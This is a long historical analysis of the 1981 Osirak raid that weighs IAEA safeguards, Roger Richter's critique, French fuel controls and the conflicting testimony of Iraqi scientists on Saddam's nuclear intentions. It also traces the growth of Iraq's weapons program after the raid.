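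The agency's detection goals are a reason for some doubt. In November 1980 it asked its specialists whether they could detect the diversion of as little as 1 kilogram of plutonium a year. They found this impracticable and recommended keeping the usual goal of 8 kilograms a year, which is at least four times what Osirak could have made inside its core. Inspectors might still have noticed smaller-scale production, since a camera can record a suspicious rod however little plutonium it contains. But the agency had not designed its system to guarantee this, and it was too confident when it said in the briefing paper that inspectors would "easily" detect the work.

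### Roger Richter's objections

The best-known critic of these safeguards was Roger Richter, an American nuclear engineer who had been an IAEA inspector since 1978. He resigned on 16 June 1981 and testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee three days later. A year earlier he had warned the US mission to the IAEA that safeguards were "totally incapable" of detecting plutonium production in large research reactors.

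Richter asked the senators to imagine inspecting Osirak. Iraq could reject inspectors by nationality, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had gone there. Inspectors gave several weeks' notice and would visit three times a year. They could not enter the hot cells or the Italian laboratories unless Iraq declared nuclear material there. There were no cameras, and the operators could remove the uranium rods from the reactor within days. Richter said that an inspector would have to ignore "the many signs" of possible secret work nearby and then file a misleading report.

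He also pointed to 100 tons of yellowcake from Portugal, which would come under full safeguards only once Iraq had purified it. By the agency's figures, making one bomb's worth of plutonium would take up to 10 tonnes of uranium rods, so the yellowcake could have supplied at least seven bombs. Richter was right that the agency could not have stopped the project just by tracking the uranium Iraq declared.

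Richter's most alarming claim was that Iraq could make 8 kilograms of plutonium in the four months between visits. That is 24 kilograms a year, more than the theoretical limit of about 20 for a 40-megawatt reactor. At 2 kilograms a year, Iraq would have made less than 0.7 kilograms in four months. Even an output much smaller than Richter's would have required a blanket, which the operators could hardly have hidden from a visitor.

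American officials answered him in an appendix to the hearings. The appendix is headed "IAEA comments", but the officials wrote it themselves and only showed it to the agency. They agreed that the existing checks would not be enough once the reactor was running, but denied that the agency would have left them unchanged. The safeguards agreement allowed up to 50 man-days of inspection a year at each of the two French reactors, including some visits without notice. Gruemm said he had planned only two or three visits a year because Iraq did not have enough fuel for a bomb. He intended to send inspectors every two weeks once there was enough fresh fuel on site.

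Richter was therefore largely right about the safeguards in force in June 1981, but he assumed they would stay the same. The IAEA had good reason to strengthen them and had started planning to do so before the raid. How far the plans had advanced is less certain. In their reply to Richter, American officials said the agency was still considering cameras. By December the IAEA was describing a draft agreement under which cameras would photograph the reactor hall and fuel stores every few minutes. Iraq had not yet signed it, though Gruemm said the country was willing to accept any measures that did not single it out. The American officials also admitted that the agency had too few staff to inspect as much as it should.

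The IAEA's answer about nationality was weaker. It said Iraq had also accepted French and Swiss inspectors, but the only visit by a Frenchman it mentioned took place in November 1981, five months after the raid. This did not refute Richter's description of the earlier inspections, although he had no evidence that the Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had missed anything.

Critics also questioned Richter's standing. Gruemm dismissed him as a former inspector who "actually was never in Iraq". According to Reiter, others objected that he had not been assigned to Iraq and had presented no specific facts. Richter had worked in the section responsible for Iraq, but he did not name Iraq when he told the senators where he had inspected reactors. His lack of first-hand experience discredits his remark about "many signs" of secret work, since he could not have seen any. But it hardly affects his account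 of the rules, which anyone with the documents could check.

Richter told the senators that there was no substitute for the IAEA. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published that October, he called the agency's inspections essential and urged governments to remove some of the restrictions on them.

### French staff and French fuel

Richter did not know how much access the French technicians would have. This was a serious omission, because they would have been in a better position than any inspector to notice misuse. Under the agreement with Iraq, they could stay until 1989. According to Reiter, they were at the reactor continuously, filed daily reports, and were often near the hot cells. One estimate put the number of foreign technicians in the hundreds. An inspector might miss uranium rods that the operators removed before he arrived, but if the operators had removed them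 before every French working day, they could not have made much plutonium.

France also controlled the fuel. Kouts thought making plutonium would take 100 to 200 kilograms of enriched uranium a year, far more than the 38 to 50 kilograms in the IAEA's three or four loads. Either way, Iraq would have had to keep ordering fuel from France, which had promised to tell the IAEA about shipments in advance. French staff at the reactor would have known whether Iraq's research could account for a large order.

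All this assumes that France would have acted on what it learned. It had a valuable contract to protect and would have been embarrassed to admit that its reactor was making bomb material. It had also given way when Iraq refused Caramel fuel. But France had refused to sell Iraq the gas-graphite reactor, which showed that it would forgo a sale to keep Iraq from having large amounts of plutonium. If its own technicians had reported misuse, it would have had even stronger reasons to stop supplying fuel.

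Former Iraqi scientists mostly thought secret production would have been difficult. Reiter quotes Imad Khadduri, who called the idea "delusional" because Iraq could not have hidden the tight refuelling schedule from the French and the IAEA. Khidhir Hamza's accounts varied. In 1998 he and David Albright wrote that Iraq had believed it could withdraw the uranium between visits and defeat the cameras. In 2000 he said that IAEA restrictions had led Iraq to plan a small secret reactor, and in 2003 he conceded, "It was difficult to cheat using that reactor." His 1998 account shows at most that Iraqi planners thought their methods would work.

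Misuse would have been harder to detect after the French technicians' right to remain expired, but France could still have stopped it by refusing to deliver more fuel.

### The interruption of 1980

Iraq had delayed inspections once before. In November 1980, after the war with Iran started and Iranian aircraft attacked Tuwaitha, the IAEA asked about access to the site. Iraq replied that all the nuclear material was intact and that it would tell the agency when inspections could safely resume. The agency answered that it, not Iraq, should judge whether the risk was acceptable. Iraq agreed, and inspectors came in January 1981. They worked at night during a blackout, using only strong flashlights in some rooms, and accounted for all the material.

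Iraq could not have used the delay to make a bomb, because the reactor had never run and there was too little fuel. The delay was also not very long by the standards of the time. The agency planned only two or three inspections a year, and it had last inspected the French fuel in June.

Even so, the episode exposed a weakness in the argument that two sets of observers would have watched the reactor. Reiter reports that some French technicians stayed through the interruption and had access to the fuel. But the war that kept the inspectors away could have driven out the French too, so the two groups were not fully independent checks on Iraq. A blackout could also have made cameras useless. A few months without inspections would have mattered little for a plutonium project lasting four years or more, but much more if Iraq had enough fresh fuel for a bomb and wanted to seize it.

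### Irradiating the fuel

A supplier can make fuel harder to steal by irradiating it before delivery, because a thief then needs shielding and remote equipment to extract the uranium.

In November 1981 inspectors found that 38 of the 39 French fuel elements had been irradiated. Osirak had never run, so the irradiation must have taken place either in France before delivery or in Iraq, under French supervision, in the small companion reactor Tammuz-2. In January 1981 the inspectors had found fuel elements stored under water, as radioactive fuel normally is, whereas the one unirradiated element they saw in November was in a rack in the reactor hall. The underwater storage is consistent with irradiation before delivery but does not prove it.

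The danger also depended on how long the fuel had been in a reactor. Gruemm treated "nearly unirradiated" fuel as almost as dangerous as fresh fuel, because Iraq could still have turned it into a bomb quickly. He put more weight on another precaution, France's plan to run Osirak long enough to make its fuel highly radioactive before handing the reactor over to Iraq.

It is uncertain whether Israel knew that the fuel was irradiated. Its ministers did not mention this when they announced the raid. Israeli intelligence had followed the fuel shipment and was reading messages between Baghdad and Paris, so it could have found out. France hid some of its precautions from Iraq but could not have hidden this one for long, because anyone handling the fuel could have detected the radiation with an ordinary meter. If Israel did know, it had less reason to fear that Iraq would quickly build a uranium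 bomb. But irradiating the fuel would not have stopped Iraq from making plutonium, which was Israel's main concern.

### If Iraq had expelled everyone

Iraq could also have ended safeguards openly. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman told an Austrian magazine that safeguards worked as long as a country respected them, but that the country could end them on its own and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. Gruemm quoted him and largely accepted the point. He wrote that expected punishment deters a government more than detection does, and asked whether UN Security Council sanctions would be as effective as the inspections.

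The fuel supply would have limited Iraq's plutonium production whether or not the Security Council acted, because the one French load would have lasted only two to four months. Khadduri also thought the shortage of fuel would have defeated any attempt to expel the French and the inspectors.

Iraq could have stockpiled fuel first, but by the IAEA's figures it would have needed 12 to 16 loads to make 8 kilograms of plutonium. That much fresh fuel contains about 140 to 185 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for five to seven uranium bombs. A government that had so much fuel and no longer cared about detection would have done better to make bombs from the uranium directly.

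The greater danger was therefore that Iraq would seize the fuel. A second French load would have raised Iraq's combined stock of French and Soviet uranium-235 from just under one significant quantity to about 35 kilograms. Inspectors visiting every two weeks would soon have discovered a seizure, but they could not have taken the fuel back.

Other governments might then have had little warning if Iraq had prepared in advance. Robert Selden, a weapons physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that a country could design a bomb and make its non-nuclear parts in secret before it had the uranium or plutonium. Iraq was not that well prepared in August 1990, when it decided to take its safeguarded fuel for a bomb but could not build one in time.

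An early warning would also have been of limited use to Israel. Its ministers believed that they could not bomb a running reactor without endangering Baghdad, and bombing the reactor would not have destroyed fuel that Iraq had already removed. France could reduce the risk of Iraq diverting fuel more effectively by sending one load at a time, taking back used fuel before sending more, and making sure that the fuel in Iraq was highly radioactive.

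## What Iraqi scientists and records say about intent before the raid

Saddam Hussein knew whether Iraq meant to misuse Osirak, and some of the scientists who worked for him may have known too. French technicians and IAEA inspectors could have made misuse hard, but they could not have known Iraq's intent. Five of the Iraqi scientists later described the program: Khidhir Hamza, Imad Khadduri, Jafar Dhia Jafar, Mahdi Obeidi and Hussein al-Shahristani. Their dates for when Iraq turned to making a bomb range from the early 1970s to the months after the raid.

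Much of this testimony dates from between 1998 and 2005, when the United States was debating whether to invade Iraq or had recently done so. Whether scientists said that Saddam had always wanted a bomb or that Israel had provoked him, their accounts helped one side of that debate or the other.

### Hamza's plan

Hamza is the main witness for a weapons effort that began long before Osirak. He earned a doctorate in theoretical nuclear physics at Florida State University in 1968, returned to Iraq in 1970 and joined the nuclear effort in 1972. By 1987 he was director general of the weapons program, according to the introduction to the American commentator Daniel Pipes's April 2001 interview with him. Reiter records that Khadduri and Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, claim Hamza was hardly involved in weapons research.

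In their 1998 article, Albright and Hamza write that the weapons program began in the early 1970s and that Hamza wrote the original plan. Under that plan, Iraq would buy complete plants for producing and separating plutonium, and the foreign suppliers would train Iraqis to run them. They say Iraq expected either to defeat the safeguards on these plants or to build secret copies of them.

Osirak's low plutonium output mattered less if Iraq meant to copy what it bought, since engineers could have learned from the reactor and built a better one elsewhere. Albright and Hamza write that before the raid Iraq had already drawn up plans for a heavy-water reactor of 20 to 40 megawatts and bought minor items for it. Such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so Iraq would not have needed French fuel. But according to Reiter, Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors a later date for the project. A plan with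 a few small purchases is also closer to a weapons option than to a weapons program.

Hamza described another early step in a May 1999 interview with Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security. He said Iraq placed a large order for ion sources with a company called IONEX in the late 1970s. An ion source gives atoms an electric charge so that magnets can steer them in a beam. Physicists use such beams in ordinary research, but the beams can also enrich uranium, because a magnet bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) treats the order as cover for enrichment work.

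Hamza himself was less definite. He had told the head of the company that Iraq wanted the equipment for ion implantation, a way of treating materials, and he insisted in the interview that this was true. He said Iraq had no enrichment project of this kind at the time and bought the equipment to gain experience. Yet he also said that in the mid-1970s he had visited Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and asked scientists there about ion sources that could handle uranium. Because the equipment had a civilian use but might later help to make a bomb, the purchase is good evidence that Iraq had the option of pursuing one, but Hamza's explanation makes it poor evidence that a weapons program already existed.

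His accounts of how he came to the work also differ. The Carnegie Endowment's *Saddam's Bombmaker* (2000), a summary of a talk he gave that November, says that the regime brought him back to Iraq to develop a nuclear bomb. Middle East Quarterly's *Saddam's Bombmaker* (2002), a review of his 2000 memoir of the same name, says that he returned to teach, to pay off his university debts. Although he wrote Iraq's plan for a bomb, the review says that he joined the nuclear effort because it seemed a fine professional challenge and did not at first take the prospect of an actual bomb seriously.

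### The alleged order of December 1979

Hamza's most important claim is that Saddam personally ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon in December 1979. Reiter repeats it as fact, but his only source is Hamza's memoir. Albright and Hamza do not mention the order in their account of the 1970s. They may have left it out because their article is mainly about what Iraq could do after the 1991 Gulf War. But they also write that Iraq's effort to produce a nuclear explosive started in the mid-1980s. If Saddam gave the order in 1979, his scientists took about five years to begin work on the bomb itself.

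Shahristani supports part of the story. His account appears in *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision* (Cigar, 2011), a study for the US Marine Corps University. He says that in 1979, the year Saddam became president, Saddam redirected the nuclear effort from peaceful to military work under a new "Strategic Program". Shahristani told Saddam that the decision to pursue nuclear weapons would cause problems for Iraqis, and he spent more than a decade in prison.

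Shahristani also says that two senior officials came to him in prison in June 1980 and offered to free him if he would work on an atomic bomb. One was Barzan, Saddam's half-brother and head of intelligence, and the other was Abd al-Razzaq al-Hashimi, the director of Iraq's nuclear agency.

Shahristani had good reason to hate Saddam, and his account makes Shahristani himself look good, but he claims to have discussed the decision with Saddam in person. Both he and Hamza therefore say that Saddam turned towards weapons in 1979, although only Hamza reports the December order. Shahristani thought the work before 1979 was peaceful, while Hamza says he had already written a weapons plan. Both may be honest, since Hamza had no reason to show such a plan to colleagues who did not need to see it.

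The prison visit also suggests that the regime had done little. Six months after the alleged order, it was trying to recruit an imprisoned scientist to work on a bomb. Jafar, its leading physicist, was also in custody, and Saddam did not release him until after the raid. A ruler in a hurry would have released Jafar sooner, unless Jafar had turned down a similar offer.

According to Cigar, the Soviet government had information before the raid that Iraq was secretly working on nuclear weapons. The Soviets estimated that Iraq would have three bombs by 1983 and five by 1985, using plutonium from the French reactor. By the IAEA's measure, five bombs need 40 kilograms of plutonium, or about 9 kilograms a year if the reactor had run from mid-1981 to the end of 1985. Osirak could have made that much only with a blanket of uranium around its core. Soviet analysts may have had good sources on what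 Iraq wanted, but they overestimated how much plutonium the reactor could make or how easily Iraq could evade the people monitoring it.

### Why Albright came to distrust Hamza

Hamza fled Iraq in August 1994 and offered to tell the CIA everything he knew in exchange for asylum. The CIA said it was not interested, and began to question him only after he went to the American embassy in Budapest in 1995, according to The Washington Post's *Saddam was on verge of a nuclear weapon, ex-chief says in book*. Because he was offering his knowledge in return for asylum, Hamza had a reason to make it sound important. He recognized this motive in other exiles, and told Pipes that a report of an Iraqi nuclear test in 1989 was "a bunch of lies" of the kind that exiles tell journalists to win asylum.

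Albright was at first Hamza's ally. In autumn 1998 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Hamza's account, *An Insider's Story* (Hamza 1998), with a companion piece by Albright. The two men published their joint article at about the same time. The US Department of Energy then paid Albright's institute for a report on how Iraq had gathered nuclear information in the United States. Hamza was to be its sole author.

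The collaboration went badly. Albright and O'Neill wrote in November 1999 that they had found Hamza's draft "deficient in several ways" and that the transcripts of his three interviews contained inconsistencies. Hamza did not respond to their comments or clear up the inconsistencies. They still thought he had provided much relevant information, and they based their own memorandum on it.

Albright was harsher about the memoir, calling it "full of technical inaccuracies" and saying that Hamza had "exaggerated his own importance", according to Times Higher Education. Reiter quotes him as saying that Hamza had "started exaggerating his experiences in Iraq". The word "started" suggests that Albright considered the earlier testimony more reliable. If so, the plan of the early 1970s deserves more trust than the order of December 1979, because Albright put his name to the article that describes the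 plan, while the order comes from the memoir. Hamza's defenders included Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, and James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA.

Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the ministry responsible for Iraq's weapons industry, made the bluntest attack on Hamza's credibility. He defected in August 1995, and UN officials questioned him on the 22nd. Reiter reports that Kamal called Hamza a "professional liar" and said that some of the documents Hamza had provided were fakes.

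Kamal's remark is weaker evidence about the 1979 order than it sounds. He knew Hamza from the weapons work of the 1980s, and he was speaking five years before the memoir came out. Kamal's charge about documents may concern papers that Hamza never supplied. In April 1995 the *Sunday Times* reported that Hamza had faxed it fifty secret documents from Greece and that Iraqi agents had then killed him. Hamza was alive, and according to a note to the interview with Pipes, he had never been to Greece or contacted the newspaper. If Kamal meant those documents, someone other than Hamza could have forged them.

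Hamza's later remarks about Osirak cast doubt on his own plan, which makes them easier to believe. In 2001 he told Pipes that cheating would have been "not so easy" because Iraq would have had only a limited time to put uranium into the reactor and take it out. The Italian laboratory was small, so extracting even a little plutonium could have taken years. He agreed with the Israeli politician Shimon Peres that the raid had been a mistake.

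His account was inconsistent. In the 2003 television interview in which he conceded that it was difficult to cheat with Osirak, he also claimed that without the raid Iraq would have had a nuclear weapon by 1990, as Reiter notes. Even the CIA's lower estimate of the reactor's output allows that date, but Iraq would have had to cheat for eight years without anyone noticing.

### Khadduri, Jafar and Obeidi

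Khadduri gives the opposite account. He worked in the nuclear program from 1968 until he left Iraq in 1998, and published a memoir, *Iraq's Nuclear Mirage*, after the American-led invasion. He repeated its main claim in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. He says he was certain before 1981 that nobody would use the program for military purposes, but that after the bombing he and his colleagues were so angry that they were ready to work on weapons.

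The institute's introduction to Khadduri's statement goes further than he does. It says the scientists did not trust Saddam with a nuclear weapon and so refused to build him one until the Israelis attacked. They could have refused only if someone had asked them, so if the institute has reported Khadduri's view correctly, his account supports Shahristani's claim that the regime was seeking bomb scientists before the raid. An open refusal would have been dangerous, as Shahristani's imprisonment shows.

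The institute presents Richard Wilson as confirming Khadduri's story, but his support adds little to the Iraqi scientists' own accounts. Wilson could only have learned what Iraq had intended from other people, probably the Iraqi scientists he knew.

Khadduri also made at least one mistake about the reactor. In a passage that Reiter quotes, Khadduri argues that the core's unique design for Caramel fuel would have ruled out making plutonium, but Iraq had refused that fuel. The mistake does not discredit his account of his own beliefs. However, his certainty that the program was peaceful is evidence of what his superiors told him, which may not have been what Saddam planned. He also had a reason to prefer this version, because it makes Israel responsible for work that he and his friends later did.

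Jafar was the most senior of the five scientists and later ran the weapons program. Reiter says the regime imprisoned him in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition, and that Saddam brought him back in September 1981. Wilson said Jafar was under house arrest and was released in early July. Both dates can be right if Jafar went free in July and took up his new post in September. In both accounts, he was in custody when Israel attacked.

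According to Reiter, who draws on the memoir Jafar published in Norway in 2005, Saddam told Jafar after the raid that Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis. He spoke of building a weapon in secret and said, "From today, that's our goal." This counts against the alleged order of 1979, since Saddam would have had no need to set the goal again. But Jafar had been locked up since about the time of the alleged order, so Saddam may have been telling him something that others had already heard.

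Jafar's detention also makes him a poor witness to the eighteen months between the alleged order and the raid, though he is an excellent one to the program's early years and to what followed his release. For those eighteen months, Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed him, has to rely on scientists who were still working.

Obeidi, who later led Iraq's work on gas centrifuges, wrote in his 2004 book *The Bomb in My Garden* of "a mismatch between idea and reality" at Osirak. This strongly suggests that someone in the program had thought of using the reactor for a bomb. But in that remark Obeidi does not date the idea or say that Saddam ordered anyone to act on it.

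The table sets the six witnesses side by side. A dash means that none of the testimony discussed here bears on the point.

| Witness | Position before the raid | Date of testimony | When Iraq turned to weapons | Osirak as a source of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamza | Physicist in the program from 1972 | 1998–2003 | Early 1970s, with an order in December 1979 | 5–7 kg a year (1998); far less than a bomb's worth a year (2003) |
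| Khadduri | Scientist in the program from 1968 | 2003 onwards | After the raid | Unsuitable, and cheating "delusional" |
| Jafar | Leading physicist, in custody from about 1979 | 2005 | After the raid, when Saddam set the goal | – |
| Obeidi | Senior scientist | 2004 | – | Too slow |
| Shahristani | Scientist, in prison by June 1980 | Published by 2011 | 1979 | – |
| Kamal | None known in the nuclear program | August 1995 | – | – |

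The witnesses agree more about the reactor than about intentions. On the reactor, Hamza, who had once given the highest Iraqi estimate, later came close to the view of Khadduri and Obeidi. They still disagree about when Iraq turned to weapons, which Hamza and Shahristani place before the raid and Khadduri and Jafar place after it. Saddam would have made that decision, so his own words are the natural check on all four accounts.

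### What Saddam said before June 1981

The captured Iraqi records include tapes and transcripts of Saddam's meetings, and Hal Brands quotes several in his article for FPRI. The dates of the meetings matter because anything Saddam said after Israel's attack may have been a reaction to it.

Saddam's earliest quoted statement about a bomb is from 3 June 1978, when he was still vice president. He told a group of military officials that if Arab armies moved against Israel, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb, and they would have to stop unless the Arabs could make the same threat in return. If the Arabs had a bomb, he said, their armies could go on fighting with conventional weapons. "For that reason they should have the atom," he said.

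Saddam Hussein expanded on the idea at a meeting of the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body, on 27 March 1979, just after Egypt and Israel had signed their peace treaty. Iraq would use the single weapon he hoped to get from the Soviet Union only if Israel attacked civilian sites in Iraq or Syria. Under its protection, Arab armies would spend months fighting for "each meter" of land they took back. Brands and Palkki add that he thought a bomb would make Iraq safer.

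The Soviet Union was unlikely to help Saddam build a bomb. When it first agreed to supply Iraq with a reactor in 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly told his subordinates to cooperate but "don't give them the bomb", according to Cigar. In 1975 Saddam asked Moscow for a more advanced reactor and apparently lost interest when Soviet officials insisted on international controls. But he accepted safeguards on the reactor he bought from France, so he cannot have objected to every kind of control.

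A third record dates from 14 December 1979, the month of the alleged order. Brands quotes a sentence from it in which Saddam says that Israel cannot survive "without erasing the whole Arab nation". The sentence shows his hostility at the time but contains no instructions.

The most explicit statement about Iraq's own need for a bomb comes from Saddam, who said that Iraqis needed "this protection" against scientific progress in Iran and Israel, and that without such a deterrent Israel would go on threatening them. It is also the hardest statement to use, because the record is from 1981 but gives no month. If he said it in the spring, it is further evidence of what he wanted before the raid. If he said it in the autumn, it may only be a response to the bombing, which would easily explain why its defensive tone is so different from his talk of a long war in 1978 and 1979.

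Even without that record, Saddam's statements in 1978 and 1979 show that he had wanted a bomb for at least three years when Israel attacked. He had little reason to deceive his own officers and colleagues about this. But in the passages that Brands quotes, he does not mention Osirak or tell his scientists to build anything.

The lack of a written order is only weak evidence that Saddam never gave an order. His regime handled such matters mostly by word of mouth, and many of the documents that did exist are gone, as Cigar points out. The Americans who questioned Saddam after his capture don't seem to have asked him how he had thought of using nuclear weapons.

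### A wish, an ignorant scientist and a missing order

Saddam's private words and Khadduri's certainty may be compatible, because Saddam spoke of the bomb to army officers and the Revolutionary Command Council, while Khadduri was a scientist at a research centre. According to Cigar, Saddam's intentions were often unclear even to people close to him, and Reiter notes that the regime compartmentalized its officials' work well before the raid. In such a system, most scientists would learn of a weapons plan only when somebody needed their help with it.

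Hamza's plan would have made it easier to keep them ignorant, because its early stages were the same as those of a civilian program. A physicist could have spent the 1970s on this work, found nothing military in it and truthfully said so thirty years later. Hamza's answer to the head of IONEX is one example, since what he told the seller was true but left out the main reason for the purchase.

If Saddam did tell a few senior scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, people at Tuwaitha might have seen little change. The scientists had no running reactor, too little enriched uranium and no means of enriching more, so the sensible next step was to get Osirak finished, which the French were already doing. Khadduri would have noticed no difference, Jafar was in custody, and Shahristani says he heard of the decision and objected. Their accounts could therefore contradict one another even if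 all three men were honest.

The evidence also fits a version in which Saddam gave no clear order. He may have talked about a bomb in front of his scientists, as he did in front of his generals, and Hamza, writing two decades later for a publisher who wanted a dramatic story, may have turned that talk into a command. Shahristani could have heard the same talk and mistaken it for a decision. The offer Shahristani received in prison is harder to explain this way, because an intelligence chief would not promise a prisoner his freedom based on idle talk. It is more likely than not that by mid-1980 Saddam had told some officials to pursue a weapon, though Hamza's date and wording remain unconfirmed.

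Searching for records of Shahristani's "Strategic Program" would test this better than searching for a single order. Financial accounts or staff lists from 1980 would be evidence of the organised effort that Braut-Hegghammer says did not exist. If the program had a name but no money, Shahristani's account of what Saddam decided and Braut-Hegghammer's account of what Iraq had done could both be correct.

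## What changed after the raid, and what that proves

Seven months after Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq opened a secret office for enriching uranium. By 1991 it had a weapons program with several thousand staff, but still no bomb. Critics of the raid say it provoked this program, while defenders say it delayed Iraq long enough for the Gulf War to stop the program. Some on each side also treat Iraq's work in the 1980s as evidence of Osirak's purpose.

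### The secret program

After the raid, Saddam told Jafar to build a weapon in secret and asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq could not. Reiter also reports that Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Jafar reportedly argued, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants.

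According to Albright, Iraq decided to enrich uranium and to either replace Osirak or build a different reactor with a plutonium separation plant. Iraqi scientists were already assessing enrichment methods, but Iraq told inspectors that its leaders chose to pursue them only after June 1981. Jafar called the attack a good catalyst and said the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without it.

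The 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, gives a fuller chronology. It is known as the Duelfer Report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. Its nuclear volume, *Nuclear*, dates the enrichment office to January 1982 and says Iraq studied several methods during the war with Iran but took serious steps only near the war's last year. In April 1987 a team under Hussein Kamal began working out what a weapons program would need. Late that year Iraq started building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and in August 1988 it started on a weapons complex at Al Athir. Iraq later said it had formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and had wanted the first by the summer of 1991.

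Tarmiya was to use electromagnetic separation, in which ion sources produce a beam of uranium and magnets bend the uranium-235 more than the uranium-238. After a half circle with a radius of one metre, the size of some Iraqi machines, the two isotopes would be about 13 millimetres apart when they reached the collectors.

This method is simple but very slow. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, report that an Iraqi ion source was designed to run at 150 milliamps for 55% of the time. By a rough calculation, one source could process about 6.4 kilograms of natural uranium a year, which contains only about 46 grams of uranium-235. Iraq wanted each plant to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, which would have taken about 300 sources even if the collectors caught every atom.

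Iraqi scientists had good reasons to accept such a slow method. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had then published much of the technology. Albright adds that the main equipment was not on export-control lists, and that a fault in one machine would not stop the others. Foreign intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts overlooked the method. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq's program, call this a major error.

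Iraq also worked on gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall. It had judged them too difficult in 1981 but turned to them in 1987, after another method went badly. From August 1988, German engineers supplied design data, and European firms sold Iraq equipment.

Iraq planned to replace Osirak but never did. According to FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on IAEA reports, talks with France broke down and Iraq began studying its own heavy-water reactor in 1984 or 1985. It let this effort, called Project 182, lapse in mid-1988 because electromagnetic separation had priority. IAEA inspectors later searched a site north of Baghdad for a rumoured underground plutonium reactor and reported to the United Nations that they had not found one.

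### From 400 scientists to 7,000

Reiter writes that after the attack the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His sources are Jafar's memoir and an interview with Hamza on CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), broadcast six weeks before the American-led invasion.

The figure of 7,000 is older than either source. Davis and Kay estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in 1992. In 1993, a year before Hamza left Iraq, the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The number is plausible, but most of these people were not scientists. Hamza told PBS that the 7,000 included several hundred people with doctorates or master's degrees and perhaps two thousand with bachelor's degrees.

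The starting figures are less reliable. Hamza has also given them as 500 people and $500 million. The United Nations experts counted about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians at Tuwaitha, so the 400 or 500 may be the staff of the research centre, who also made isotopes and studied crystals. If so, Reiter is comparing a mainly civilian centre with a weapons program. The $400 million also looks too low, because Davis and Kay say the loss of Osirak alone cost Iraq $750 million. They estimate that the whole program from 1981 to 1991 was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, which suggests that Reiter's $10 billion is a ten-year total, not a yearly budget.

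The timing also makes it hard to attribute all this growth to the raid. In 1982 the enrichment office had no more than several hundred staff, and most of them came from Iraq's existing atomic energy commission. In the first years after the raid, Iraq mainly gave its scientists new work. The large construction projects, and probably most of the hiring, came six or seven years later.

### What Iraq had in January 1991

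In August 1990, Iraq made an emergency plan to build a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel within six months, which shows how far it still was from making its own bomb material. The scientists planned to build 50 centrifuges to enrich about 14 kilograms of the Soviet uranium from 80% to 93%. According to FAS, the plan might have provided enough material for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, but the IAEA found no sign of practical progress on the centrifuges.

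The table compares this plan with the two enrichment projects. The figures come from Davis and Kay, Albright, FAS and the Iraq Survey Group. The centrifuge date is Jafar's estimate, which Reiter reports.

| Source of uranium | State of the work in January 1991 | Goal | Earliest date for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation at Tarmiya | 8 of 70 main machines running, 17 in assembly | 15 kg a year | 1992 or 1993 |
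| Gas centrifuges | One machine on a test stand | 1,000 machines making 10 kg a year | 1993 or 1994 |
| Safeguarded reactor fuel | Ready to start extracting uranium | One bomb in six months | End of 1991 |

The dates are optimistic because Iraq's 15 kilograms is well below the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms, and the machines at Tarmiya were running far less than planned. Iraq declared that the plant had made only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched on average to 4%.

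Iraq also lacked a finished weapon. Its design was too heavy for its missiles, and its own scientists thought they could not assemble a device before the end of 1992. In April 1992 the IAEA asked weapon designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia to study captured Iraqi documents. The designers reportedly concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years if Iraq had kept to its broad program. Other experts thought a crash effort using the reactor fuel could have produced a bomb in 6 to 24 months.

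### What American analysts expected

On 1 July 1981, American intelligence agencies assessed the likely consequences of the raid in the CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq*. They noted that Saddam had responded by suggesting that other governments give the Arabs a nuclear deterrent against Israel. They thought such statements would probably make many countries less willing to sell Iraq nuclear technology, and that rebuilding would take several years. They also thought Saddam had acted with restraint because the war with Iran was his main concern and he wanted Arab support for it.

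Richard Betts came closer to what happened when he predicted in September 1981 that the raid would increase interest in nuclear weapons throughout the Arab world.

In June 1983 CIA analysts still expected Iraq to seek another reactor. Their paper *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* suggested that Iraq might prefer a power station, because Israel would face much stronger censure for bombing one. Iraq had set up its secret enrichment office seventeen months earlier.

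### Tamsett and Reiter

In 2004, Jeremy Tamsett argued that the raid had worked, since Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Without Osirak, he wrote, Iraq had to give up plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replied in 2005 that Iraq could not have obtained much plutonium from Osirak, and that the raid may have sped up Iraq's effort to build a bomb by making Saddam more determined.

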